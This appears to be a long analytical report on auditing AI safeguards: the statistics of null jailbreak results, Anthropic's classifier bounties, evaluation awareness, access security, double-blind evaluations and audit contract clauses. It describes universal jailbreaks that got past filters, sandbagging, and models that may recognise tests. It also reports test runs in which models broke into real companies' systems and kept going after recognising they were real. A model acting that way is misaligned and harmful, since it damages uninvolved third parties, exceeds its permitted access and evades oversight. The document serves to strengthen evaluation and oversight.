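Suppose the auditors use their whole budget, accept help wherever they get stuck, and still never get a forbidden answer out of the system customers use. One genuine break would have refuted the claim that the system is robust, but finding none supports the claim only to the extent that the search was likely to find a break if one existed. Statisticians call this probability the power of a test. An afternoon spent trying an old list of jailbreaks has almost no power against a well-defended model, so its failure is almost no evidence of robustness.

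### How much can failed attempts rule out?

In the simplest case, every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weak system will sometimes survive by luck, so statisticians calculate a 95% upper bound on *p*, which is the value at which *n* straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

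After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be 1%. An attacker who makes 500 attempts at that rate has a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for larger audits.

| Clean attempts in the audit | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance for an attacker with 500 tries at that rate | With 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
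| 300 | 1% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 63% |
| 584,000 | 0.0005% | 0.3% | 5% |

To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the auditors need about 58 attempts, all unsuccessful, for every try the attacker can make. If they only match the attacker's number of tries, the attacker's chance could still be as high as 95%. For an attacker with about 10,000 tries, the auditors would need 584,000 attempts, which would cost less than $6,000 at one cent per automated query. Each strategy from Zhang and colleagues' experts cost about $7, and at that price the same number of attempts would cost about $4 million.

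The probability that the system is safe also depends on how likely a weakness was before the audit began, so the 95% isn't that probability, though people often read it that way. Suppose that 90 of 100 similar systems have a jailbreak that a skilled team could find, and that an audit with 80% power examines all 100. It finds 72 of the jailbreaks and misses 18. Those 18 systems pass along with the ten sound ones, so 18 of the 28 passes (64%) are false. These numbers are invented, but 90% isn't far-fetched, since by late 2025 AISI had broken every system it had tested.

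### When attempts learn from one another

When attackers adapt, their attempts aren't independent. Their chance of success may stay near zero for 29 hours, then jump to nearly 100% once somebody has the right idea.

Suppose the 300 clean attempts were 30 wordings of each of ten ideas, and that an idea either works in every wording or in none. The auditors have then in effect made only ten attempts, and the exact upper bound on the success rate is 26% per idea instead of 1% per attempt. The count can also understate the evidence, because attackers who quickly drop hopeless ideas explore more of the possible attacks than a program that makes 300 random attempts. The 3/*n* rule is reliable only for attacks drawn at random from a fixed pool, and only against attackers who draw from the same pool.

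*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from failed attempts. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that it refuses today might work once in ten thousand repeats. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by repeating the prompt many times or, with less computation, from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a known harmful answer. Two prompts that both failed may have very different elicitation probabilities.

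The best prompt in a large batch is usually more effective than the best in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that the improvement often follows a regular pattern. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the output being tested for. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. They estimate this factor from the ten most effective prompts in a small test and use it to predict *Q*(*n*) for a larger number of prompts.

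Suppose the top 1% of prompts work at least once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% at least once in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 will work about 0.2% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen only refusals. An attacker who found the 1.7% prompt and repeated it 100 times would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

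The team tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how well the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. That margin is wide, but the forecast is more informative than a bare count of refusals. The team also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt works often, because many small chances add up.

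The main drawback for a robustness audit is that these simulated attackers didn't adapt. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and they never forecast more than a thousandfold increase. The method can therefore estimate what happens when many people make similar attempts, but it can't predict whether one of them will invent a new kind of attack.

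### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show what can happen to a null result under further attack. The classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

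*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-stage evaluation. The first stage tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they report. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over two months. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer them all. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

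Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), puts the testers' effort at more than 3,000 hours. The paper's central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the announced figure is cautious. Sharma and colleagues inferred the hours from usage logs and calibrated them against the testers' own reports, which they say could make the estimate too high.

The testers failed to break the prototype, but it was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and Anthropic couldn't have sold it. A filter that refused everything would withstand any number of hours of attack, so a null result means little unless the report also gives the rate of wrongful refusals.

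The result also depended on a strict definition of success. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak for some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, a jailbreak that answered eight of the ten would count as universal. But Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested. Testers had often made the questions sound almost harmless, or asked for answers so long that they met the grading criteria through length alone.

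One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had installed the filters, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count the report, because the filter itself had worked. That is fair if the claim concerns only the filter, but an attacker who gets forbidden text through a faulty installation has still broken the system as a whole.

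In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Over the next two days, four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. If the trial had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second null result.

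The two outcomes conflict less than they seem. If people find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test will find none 44% of the time, and a 4,720-hour test will find none 28% of the time. The comparison is rough because the trial covered a narrower subject and its filters were probably the newer, less strict kind. An automatic grader also gave participants quick feedback, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. But a few thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is not strong evidence that several thousand more would also produce none.

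### What later versions showed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty tests at Anthropic. A finding counts as high-risk if one jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
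| Separate input and output filters, as in early 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None with detail close to an unprotected model's |
| The same arrangement, with a first stage that reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

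The last design, which Anthropic calls production-grade, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. The low refusal rate makes this null result more useful than the one from 2025. It is less clear whether the design is also harder to break than the earlier ones. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks, so a design no better than the first would still show none about a third of the time. Such a design would have at most one high-risk finding about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the tests.

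The third row is a clearer warning. After 569,000 attempts, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of full universal jailbreaks below one in 190,000. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools. The bound didn't cover these experts because they weren't like the bounty hunters.

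By May 2026, deployed versions had also failed against an automated attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest filters on three Claude models, while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%. One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the production-grade filters protected in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, although Anthropic may have updated the filters since those tests.

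### Flaws that look useless

Whether an audit ends in a null result can also depend on what the team does with minor findings. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some circumstances, let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. Other protections seemed to make both flaws unusable. If CAISI had stopped there, it could truthfully have reported two apparently harmless flaws and no working attack.

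Getting from there to the working attack took knowledge of both conventional software security and AI agents. OpenAI says CAISI's team had expertise in both and used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. A team that knew only one field might well have given up. The details come from OpenAI; NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the specific improvements.

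An audit report should list near misses and explain why each one failed. If a flaw is harmless only because another safeguard blocks it, the provider needs to know before changing that safeguard.

### How can an audit measure its own power?

The most direct way to measure how well an audit finds weaknesses is to plant some. Someone outside the audit team secretly weakens a test copy of the system, perhaps by making a filter ignore one language, and then sees whether the auditors notice. Airports do much the same when they send fake weapons through their scanners. If the auditors find 16 of 20 planted weaknesses, their estimated detection rate for weaknesses of that kind is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. Even a team that finds ten out of ten might have a true detection rate of only 74%.

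Planted weaknesses may still be easier to find than natural ones, and a provider would benefit from planting easy ones, so a third party should choose which weaknesses to plant. Anthropic's installation fault was in effect a weakness planted by accident. At least one bounty hunter exploited it, but nobody knows how many others came close and missed it.

Auditors can also record when they make each new finding. In the public trial of Anthropic's filters, all four complete successes came in the last two days, which is a good reason to think more time would have produced more. A team that finds nothing new in its last two weeks has better reason to stop, provided it was still trying new ideas. Auditors can also count how many successful attacks exploit the same weakness. If 6 of 30 successful attacks each exploited a weakness that no other attack did, the standard Good–Turing estimate gives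 the next success about a 20% chance of exposing a new weakness.

A second team can reveal what the first one missed. Suppose team A finds 12 weaknesses, team B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses such teams can find, which makes the total about 20. Between them the teams have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate will be too low if the teams have similar training and tend to find the same things. The method doesn't work if neither team finds anything. In that case, the most useful second team is one that works very differently from the first, as the experts outside Anthropic's bounty did.

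All of these measures depend on correct scoring. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to confirm that it hadn't just fooled the scoring system. For a null result, auditors need to check the recorded failures instead. In Anthropic's public trial, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Most users ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

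Checking a small random sample of failures isn't enough to rule out missed successes. If a chemist reads 300 randomly chosen failures and agrees with the grader every time, the error rate could still be as high as 1% under the 3/*n* rule. Among 198,000 attempts, that could mean nearly 2,000 missed successes. It makes more sense to start with answers that scored just below the threshold, refusals by the grader, and attempts by the most successful attackers.

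Often, though, reviewers read only what the grader has flagged. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes Anthropic's account of its search for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the sampled ones it had marked as suspicious. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging but conceded that a subtle, unspoken form could easily escape such a check.

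Missing a single successful attack can turn a robustness audit's result from a correct fail into a false pass. Missed cases matter much less in an ordinary benchmark. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions three cases of cheating on one benchmark that the original detector had missed. Correcting them lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### When the model may recognise the test

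Even perfect scoring can't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, and they usually look for it in what the model writes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used a language model to scan transcripts from a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that Claude doubted the scenario. The scans found no explicit disbelief in transcripts where Claude had a chance to sabotage research.

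The AI running those tests could rewind a conversation and try a different approach when the target model became suspicious. The final version of each conversation therefore tended to show less suspicion than the abandoned ones. An auditor who counted only the final versions would underestimate how often the model had recognised a test.

Evaluation awareness probably distorts jailbreak tests less than tests of whether a model deceives people. A real jailbreaker's prompt can look just like an auditor's, so the model has little to tell them apart by, and a separate filter may work the same whether or not the model recognises the test. Prompt injection tests are more vulnerable, because a simulated bank with three customers and an invented website may look fake. Auditors could check for this by running the same attack in a crude simulation and in a realistic copy of the customer's system. If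 the attack fails more often in the crude simulation, the model may be recognising the test, and a null result there is weak evidence of robustness.

Apollo Research may have faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* says that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of the model, but gives no reason. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis on LessWrong, says Apollo declined because the model's evaluation awareness was too high for meaningful results. That explanation is second-hand, but it fits what Apollo has found in other models.

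Apollo has sometimes reported findings despite high evaluation awareness. In September 2025 it found strong awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still reported evidence that the model was sandbagging. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Evidence of misbehaviour can stand even if the model suspected a test, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because the model may have behaved well only because of that suspicion.

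If the second-hand explanation is right, Apollo was correct to withhold a verdict, because readers could easily have taken a clean report as reassurance. Anthropic released the model, and the LessWrong analysis criticizes its system card for treating Apollo's lack of results as a minor procedural detail. Auditors who can't reach a conclusion should say so as prominently as they would report a successful attack, and list the further tests they would need.

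## Why do providers limit access, and what lowers the risk?

Much of what helps an auditor would also help a criminal or a competitor. For example, filter scores show a tester which attacks are getting closer to succeeding, and they would show the same to anyone who stole the tester's password. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

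*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) contains the fullest list of the security risks. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and security firms. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders get to see, supported the project, but the paper argues for making deeper access safe rather than refusing it.

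### What has happened and what providers fear

Leaked weights are the worst loss for a provider, because anyone with a copy can run the model without filters or account bans, and the provider can't get it back. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Of their examples, this is the closest to a leak through an auditor. It is a good reason not to hand out copies of the weights, but a much weaker reason to stop auditors from working with weights that stay on the provider's machines.

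A competitor can also copy a model by training a new one on the original's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models with automated queries. The allegation concerns OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, not audit access, but automated attacks such as GCG also send huge numbers of queries, and a grey-box auditor may get word probabilities, which make copying easier. A thorough audit and an attempt at copying could therefore look much alike in the provider's logs.

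Internal signals and documents could help a rival rebuild parts of a model or repeat the methods used to train it. Researchers have shown they could steal part of a commercial language model and recover some of GPT-2's training data. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. The danger is real, but none of these cases involved an auditor.

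Providers fear that an auditor, or someone using an auditor's account, will ask a helpful-only model for the help that safeguards exist to prevent. They also worry that a working universal jailbreak will leak from the auditors' files before anyone has fixed it. Hurel and colleagues give no example of either, but they describe security failures at other outside firms. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data. An Anthropic contractor also left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to the public, though apparently no one misused it. A small auditing firm could make the same mistakes. Hurel and colleagues add that companies disclose few incidents, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that auditors are safe.

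Staff time is the most certain burden on providers, because every serious audit takes some, as OpenAI's work with the UK institute did. The people who can help the auditors may also be the ones preparing the release. If the auditors find a serious problem in the last week, the provider may have to either delay the release or go ahead with a known weakness.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), which argues for more outside access, accepts that companies' concerns about security, privacy and intellectual property are legitimate. But a provider that simply dislikes scrutiny can cite the same concerns, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are sincere. The case for secrecy depends on what each permission would expose. It is strong for weights and training methods but much weaker for a filter's decisions on the auditor's own prompts, because these reveal something about one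 filter that the provider can later change.

### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, security tests also harmed uninvolved organisations. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations over six of those runs. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities.

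In these tests, the model had to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional target had the same name as the company's web address. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
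- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

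The earliest incidents date from April, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of these 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs.

Models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether it had affected other clients. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular later found that the incidents its customers had disclosed came from a single test scenario, fixed the problem and notified those affected.

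The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of accident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Its internal evaluations resumed after a short pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that external evaluations had also resumed. Outside evaluators therefore lost at most 39 days, but many of them get less time than that with a model before its release.

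Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test must run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluators check the seal before every evaluation and have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. Each prompt must state which systems are off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), because falsely telling Claude there was no internet had led it to treat real companies as part of the exercise. An automatic monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

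All this takes time that auditors would otherwise spend attacking, and a sealed environment may look less real to the model, which can make a null result weaker evidence. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will first work out with the evaluators whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays. The burden is lightest for audits of weapons-related jailbreaks, where the model usually only has to write an answer, and heavier for cyber jailbreaks. Once a cyber jailbreak works, the auditors have a capable hacking agent with no effective safeguards, and they may need to let it finish a long task to show that the jailbreak is genuine.

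These accidents are a poor reason to tell auditors less, because the harm didn't come from an outsider leaking Anthropic's secrets. Neither company knew how the test machines were connected, and closer checks by both might have exposed the fault in April.

### Which access carries which risk?

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate each risk for each kind of access. They rate a risk high when the access is a primary means of causing the harm, medium when it makes the harm noticeably easier, and low when it contributes only indirectly. The table below regroups their ratings and leaves out combinations they consider not applicable. "Tampering" means altering the model itself, "reconstruction" means learning enough to build something similar, and "harmful use" covers real-world attacks made with the model's help.

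| Access to | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers and related signals | Jailbreaks | Theft, harmful use, stolen logins, access left open | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, harmful use, stolen logins | |
| Internals, with permission to change them | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, access left open | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen logins | |
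| Settings, such as system prompts | | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen logins, access left open | Tampering |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Tampering, harmful use, stolen logins | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen logins | Tampering, harmful use |
| Tools and connections around the model | Access left open | Jailbreaks | |
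| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins, access left open | Theft, tampering, harmful use, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

Permission to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall, but a robustness auditor can often do without it. For example, to test the model with its filters off, the auditor only needs the provider to switch them off.

The ratings don't measure how much risk an auditor adds. The matrix rates the jailbreak risk from ordinary queries as high, but once a model is on sale, every customer can send those queries, so a few auditors add very little risk. An auditor's access adds more risk before release, or when it includes word probabilities. The matrix also has no row for a helpful-only model, although such a model is one of the most useful things an auditor of safeguards can borrow and one of the most worrying to lose.

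Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. A provider could use the matrix to decide which protections a permission needs. Not every "high" rating is grounds for refusal, because the rating covers both a leaked test report and stolen weights.

### What each protection allows and costs

Providers usually give access through a restricted interface. The model stays on the provider's machines, and auditors can use only the functions the provider chooses, such as reading filter scores or fine-tuning a copy that also stays there. This is enough for human red-teaming, most automated attacks and tests of a helpful-only model. But auditors can't do anything the provider's engineers didn't build in, the provider can normally read every prompt, and auditors have to trust that the interface connects them to the right model.

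On-site work suits material that is too sensitive to send out. After the Hugging Face break-in, three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this level of access to test models properly, though Apollo is preparing to offer such evaluations itself. Working on site takes up the hosts' time and may leave auditors without their own tools. A small firm also can't station people at five companies at once, and auditors who rely on their hosts every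 day may find it harder to write a harsh report.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts data in memory, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. An enclave could let auditors run approved tests on a model's internals without being able to copy the weights. This takes a lot of engineering and still requires trust in whoever makes and runs the hardware. The security firm CENSUS tested such a setup on Google's cloud and found the basic protections worked as intended. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* also reports that some of the low-level software came without source code for outsiders to inspect, and that users had to trust interfaces run by the vendors.

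Least privilege means giving each person only the permissions their task needs. One auditor might see filter decisions while another reads the training documents, so that a stolen password exposes only some of the material. Narrow access can still be valuable. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors got most of the benefit of full access from a single layer. But auditors follow leads, and a good lead may need a permission that nobody listed at the start. If approval takes a week, a four-week audit loses a quarter of its time. The provider should have someone on call who can approve requests within a day.

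Setting accounts to expire automatically ends access that people forget to close. This takes almost no effort, but it can lock auditors out when they need to retest a weakness the provider has fixed. A short renewal for retesting would solve this.

Audit trails record who did what, with which version and settings. They don't prevent accidents, but Anthropic needed stored transcripts to find out in July what had gone wrong in April. SC Media's commentary suggests asking an evaluator whether, three months later, it could tell a client which runs had used a faulty configuration. The logs also create risks, because the transcripts of a successful audit contain working jailbreaks. If the provider keeps them, it also has a complete record of the auditors' methods.

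### Hiding the test from the provider

A provider that can read the test prompts can train its model on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could teach a model to behave safely only on the tasks in the test. A provider can also train on the prompts by accident, if they end up in a later training set through its logs.

Under the older arrangements, either the evaluator risked exposing the test by sending prompts to the provider's interface, or the provider risked exposing the model by handing over the weights. Google had long relied on contracts and promises not to log the prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). With mutual privacy, the test stays hidden from the provider and the model stays hidden from the evaluator, and they share only an agreed result.

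OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an early trial between Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024 used only public material. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download. In August 2026, Google and its partners announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the joint technical report, describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The auditing institute AVERI ran this test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second one with its own private prompts.

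Each side also brings code, which could be written to leak the other side's data despite the encryption. Google's code for running the model could copy the prompts, for instance. Each side therefore needs to check the other's code, but that code contains trade secrets too. In the solution MINT Research describes, each side may hide sensitive passages of its code, as long as these use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. Both sides approve the programs, and the attestation lets them confirm what the enclave will run before the encrypted weights and prompts go in. The answers go only to the recipient they agreed on. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, and gave Google a confidential report.

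The pilot fell short of the full design. Adapting all of Google's code proved too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation, so an evaluator who distrusts Google still has to trust it at that step. The model was small enough to fit on one graphics processor. The technical report cites measurements from the chip maker Nvidia that put the computing overhead below 5%, and says that the legal agreements and code review were the larger burden.

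The partners published no safety score, so the pilot is evidence only about the method, not about Gemini. The method best suits fixed sets of prompts, which lose most of their value when they leak. Adaptive attacks are harder to run this way, because a human team may change its tools every day and both sides would have to approve each new program. The filters would also have to run inside the enclave, or the auditors would be testing only part of what customers use.

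The same technology could also help customers. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using enclaves to let users verify that the model they are using meets the audited standard. That would help with the common doubt about whether the version on sale is the one the auditors attacked.

Mutual privacy conflicts with monitoring tests live and with fixing the weaknesses they find. After the accidents of 2026, providers have good reason to want dangerous tests monitored live, but they can't do this themselves if they can't see the prompts. The auditors would have to run the monitor, or both sides could approve one that works inside the enclave and raises an alarm without revealing the prompts. Providers also need to see successful attacks to fix the weaknesses behind them. The auditors could keep everything hidden until they have settled their verdict, then hand over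 the attacks that worked and save their unused prompts for the next version.

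## What do audit contracts allow and forbid?

Before an audit starts, the provider and the auditors agree in writing what each side may do. The contract usually includes a non-disclosure agreement, which requires the auditors to keep what they learn secret. Routine-looking clauses can change the verdict. Even auditors with four weeks, skilled attackers and a view of the filters' decisions can report a false pass if the provider gave them an unusually strict version to attack. If the provider can block the report, the public may never hear about a break the auditors find.

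The table covers twelve common clauses, with invented wording in the last column.

| Clause | What it protects | How it can bias the verdict | Wording that limits the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Staff time; systems unrelated to the claim | The provider leaves out its weakest domain or language | "The report will list every exclusion and who asked for it." |
| System version | The provider's freedom to keep improving the model | Customers get a weaker version than the auditors attacked | "The provider will list all differences between the tested and released versions." |
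| Query quota | Computing capacity; protection against copying | Attackers run out of queries before they run out of ideas | "The provider will answer requests for more within one working day, and the report will record refusals." |
| Logging of prompts | The ability to investigate accidents | The provider trains on the test, or auditors hold back their best attacks | "The provider will use logs only to investigate incidents, and never for training." |
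| Talks with staff | Staff time; trade secrets | Auditors hear only from people the provider chose | "Auditors may contact anyone who works on the safeguards." |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets; working jailbreaks | Auditors can't explain how they reached the verdict | "The verdict, the methods in outline and these terms are not confidential." |
| Review before publication | Accuracy; a last check for secrets | The report appears long after the launch, or never | "The provider has ten working days to comment. The auditors may then publish." |
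| Redaction | Details useful to criminals or rivals | The evidence for a bad finding disappears | "The provider may redact only the categories in the annex, and the report will mark each cut." |
| Payment | Auditors' ability to do the work | Auditors go easy in the hope of another contract | "The fee is fixed and due whatever the auditors find." |
| Legal protection | Auditors, from lawsuits and account bans | Auditors avoid attacks that might break a rule | "The provider authorises attacks on the listed systems and will not sue or suspend the auditors for them." |
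| Retesting | The chance to fix weaknesses | A clean retest replaces the original failure | "The report will keep the first result, and the retest will include new attacks." |
| Termination | A way out after a leak or an accident | The provider ends an audit that is going badly | "If either side stops early, the auditors may publish that fact and their findings so far." |

Under most of these wordings, the provider keeps its protection but must disclose how it used that protection. For instance, a provider may have a good reason to exclude Arabic from an audit, but readers need to know that nobody tested in Arabic.

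The legal clause can cover only attacks on the provider's own systems, because a provider can't authorise attacks on anyone else's. In the accidents of 2026, models under test broke into the systems of companies that had not agreed to any testing. Auditors who test AI agents therefore also need a list of the systems that are in scope, and a clause on who pays if a model attacks systems outside that list.

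Retesting needs new attacks because a provider can easily block the exact jailbreaks it has just received without stopping similar ones.

### Quotas, logs and grading

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on the risks of advanced technology, surveyed AI companies about their outside testing. Google DeepMind said it gave testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro higher query limits than public or business customers. It set these limits, such as requests per minute or tokens per day, according to the tester and the kind of test. xAI described similar caps for Grok 4. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-4.6, reported no limits on rate or volume.

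A daily query cap too high to affect a team of human experts can still rule out an automated attack such as GCG, which needs hundreds of thousands of queries. The audit report should therefore state the cap and whether the attackers ever reached it.

Google said that it doesn't log or keep testers' prompts or the model's replies, although testers may agree to share them so that Google can fix a problem. Anthropic uses settings that prevent storage, and OpenAI offers such settings on request where technically feasible. Auditors have to trust these promises unless they use something like the enclaves in Google's double-blind pilot.

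Google said that the outside testers, whom it didn't name, chose their own methods, but that its own staff rated how serious the harmful outputs were and wrote the reports. Because Google decided what the results meant, this was outside red-teaming and not a third-party audit.

### What OpenAI lets testers publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers may use their results in non-commercial research if they get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and disclose none of its confidential information.

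One excerpt's definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", everything they output, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. A model, including any individual version or snapshot, is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the public by the tester's proposed publication date. If auditors break a model in March and OpenAI releases it in April, this confidentiality restriction lapses in April, but it stays if OpenAI cancels the release. Results from a helpful-only model would therefore normally remain confidential, because OpenAI doesn't release such models for its closed services.

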